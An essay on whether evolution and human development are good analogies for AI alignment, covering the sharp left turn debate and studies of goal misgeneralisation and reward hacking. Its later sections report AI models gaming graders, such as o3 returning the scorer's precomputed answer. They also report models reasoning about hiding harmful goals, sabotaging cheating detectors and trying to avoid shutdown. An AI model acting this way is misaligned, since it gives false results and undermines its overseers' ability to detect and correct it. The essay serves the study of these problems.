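In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems will start to work well in areas far beyond their training, including ones that allow them to reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees haven't. He expects their alignment not to carry over to these areas. Human history seems to provide a precedent. Our brains have changed little in the past hundred thousand years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft, and have invented contraception, which lets them avoid the reproduction that evolution selected for.

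Pope thinks the unequal loops fully explain this leap. In most species, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Human culture saves some of the learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reaches the next, he estimates that culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. (This treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. That is very rough, but the ratio could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting the argument.)

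AI development has no comparable store of wasted learning to recover. Developers train many models from scratch, but each new one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing all the earlier work would speed up progress only modestly. To repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward made no mention of human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the process that built it, and never intervene. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers still have to design safe fuel tanks, but this company's accidents can't teach them how.

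Pope thinks AI progress could suddenly speed up for other reasons. AI systems might take over much of AI research, or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and most safety methods to keep working. RLHF, for example, should still work if developers find a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it is trained on. He is less confident about interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because its tools often depend on the network's particular design. Pope urges researchers to test these forecasts by checking whether each new advance in capability weakens existing safety methods.

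His explanation of the human leap is convincing, and it removes the main historical reason to expect a sharp left turn. But AI could still take one for other reasons. Byrnes reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) and traces part of the disagreement to how closely people expect to supervise AI systems. If people check most of what a model learns, its good behaviour may generalise as far as its abilities do. If AI systems learn by themselves for years, as human societies did, developers will have much less influence on what they come to value. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. Continual learning would make this disagreement more pressing, because a model's knowledge would keep building up after its developers had finished training it.

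### Did evolution fail?

The argument treats evolution as though it had an aim and missed it. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, it is technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, such as long legs when prey is fast and thick fur when winters are cold, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. By contrast, somebody chooses a training loss, and it usually stays the same throughout a stage of training.

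A reader of that essay agreed that the usual wording is sloppy but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. That seems fair. In Lande's equation, a population's average traits move up the slope of log fitness. Nobody set that slope as a goal, but we can still ask how closely human desires follow it.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that humans follow evolution's goal of reproduction very well. There are more than eight billion people and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees in the wild, so by that standard our species is a huge success. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that most people do want there to be future people who resemble them. It also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, if it had distracted our ancestors from the work that led to industry. A reader objected that nobody could measure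 that. The reader said we can measure how many babies people have, and that people do far better than chance but far worse than they could.

Women now have about 2.2 children on average, down from about five in the 1950s, and in more than half of all countries they have too few to keep the population steady without immigration. As people became richer and got access to contraception, most chose smaller families. The population grew mainly because fewer children died. Cannell's numbers do show that a rough set of desires can serve reproduction well for a very long time. But if an AI system served its developers equally well until it gained some new power comparable to contraception, its earlier record would not be very reassuring.

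### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that AI training differs from evolution in several ways. Evolution was not directed at producing people who would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas AI developers will try to make models behave as intended in such conditions. Developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can adjust an individual network in detail and use interpretability tools to look inside it. They can also train away a general desire to replicate or gain power, while natural selection strongly favours such desires.

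Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the role of the analogy. In Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to support only the claim that training shapes a system's preferences in complicated ways that we don't understand well. Its pessimism also depends on the premises that some of these complications will be hard to detect or repair, and that others will emerge only after an AI has reflected on its goals, corrected itself or built new AIs. Another reader thought this account was generous because the book doesn't separate the steps so carefully.

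Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives, which balance out under training conditions but not necessarily elsewhere. He sees signs of conflicting drives in current models and thinks developers' fixes are often shallow. For example, a model that behaves well in English may stop doing so when the user switches to Portuguese.

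MacAskill answered that he does take the danger seriously. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example. He rejects the book's near-certainty. Gillen and Bensinger defend the weak conclusion well in their replies, but they reach the strong one only by adding premises that need support from something other than evolution.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. He would expect humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction to be friendly across the whole range of present human behaviour, though the method might break down at abilities far beyond ours. Critics say the analogy leaves out how a system's options change as it becomes more capable. A chatbot can do little, but a much more capable system might be able to seize power, and nobody can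 safely test how it would use that opportunity, just as giving a possibly disloyal general one battalion at a time won't reveal what he would do with the whole army. Developers could instead try to convince a model that it already had such power, but a sufficiently capable model might not believe them. The difficulty of running a realistic test is a serious problem for MacAskill's point about testing, but less so for his point about interpretability.

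Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), questions whether Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from the way networks learn, because he was already predicting alien values in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She adds that today's models learn from human text, and that when they misbehave, their motives are usually familiar, even if the behavior is alarming. For example, Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that much more capable systems may be different. Collier agrees that present methods may not be enough for such systems, but says their book doesn't properly explain why studying current models can't help.

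### People don't simply want reward

If training resembles a childhood, we should look at how people come to want things, and what we find is only partly reassuring. Pope, who prefers this comparison, thinks people's values usually have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up with a dog they loved probably wouldn't want a world without dogs, even after becoming very powerful.

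But people don't simply want whatever activates the brain's reward circuits. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate those circuits as strongly as possible but kill a member of the person's family. Most people wouldn't press it. Many people also refuse to try heroin because they know how rewarding it is. Both choices would be mistakes if we judged people only by how much reward they collect.

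This is good for the families but a warning for developers, who choose what to reward and hope the model will come to value it. The model may instead come to value something else that happened to accompany the reward. So on the lifetime view, too, training for a goal needn't produce a system that wants it.

Some human values are also hard to trace to any reward. One of Pope's readers gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the enormous number of people who could live in the distant future. Nothing that happens to those people can reward him during his lifetime. Another reader answered that culture took thousands of years to develop the idea that we might influence the distant future, and that developers could train AI systems to imitate the thinking behind such concerns. A language model's training data certainly includes writing about these concerns, but this means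 that rewards alone won't determine the model's values, just as they don't determine a person's.

### Goals in trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the evolution analogy to estimating casualties in the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, when even poor evidence about this war would be more useful. Researchers now have direct evidence about what networks learn to pursue.

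In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game that rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *IABIED Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this kind of example, though it would have helped their case.

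Another of the group's games is closer to the story about sweets. Agents earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. In training, keys were scarcer than chests, so it made sense to collect every key. In new levels where keys outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong purpose. It can happen even when a model's weights don't change. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) showed the language model Gopher examples in which it had to ask for two missing numbers before working out a sum. When they gave it a sum with nothing missing, it still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?"

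These cases support the weak conclusion, but the systems were simple, and nothing in CoinRun's training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. The results also don't show that the agents searched for plans the way Hubinger's mesa-optimisers do, because an agent with a habit of running to the right would behave in much the same way.

Later studies looked at reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead it found the correct answer already calculated by the scoring program and returned it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Our ancestors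 couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas o3 cheated even though it could recognise what the user wanted.

Training a model to cheat can also change its other behaviour. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on about a thousand mostly harmless examples of exploiting a flawed grading method. In one example, a model filled its answer with words the grader checked for. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator or tried to avoid shutdown, though nothing in the examples mentioned either. This resembles the insecure-code result from Betley's group. In an expanded version of that study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, some models gave harmful answers in up to half of cases.

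Taylor's models copied examples of cheating that people had prepared. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, tested what happens when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning. In their main experiment (November 2025), they further trained a pre-trained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick makes a program exit early and report success before the tests have finished. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training where such tricks worked.

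Once the model learned to cheat, it also scored higher on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide harmful goals in about half of its answers. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the resulting detectors were only 65% as effective as normal ones. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. This supports Bensinger's complaint about shallow fixes.

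The researchers got better results from a much simpler remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with insecure code, the persona account of Marks and colleagues can explain why permission makes a difference. The result also fits Collier's point about familiar motives. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training, since the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where they worked.

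These findings don't depend on comparing training to evolution or childhood. If a reward fits several goals equally well, it can't determine which of them a network will learn. Rewarding the same behaviour can also have very different effects elsewhere, depending on what the model has already learned to associate with it. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the instructions made the difference, so no one could have predicted from the scores alone how the model would behave outside its programming tasks. Developers have to test that behaviour directly, and neither analogy can replace test results for systems more capable than any they have tested.
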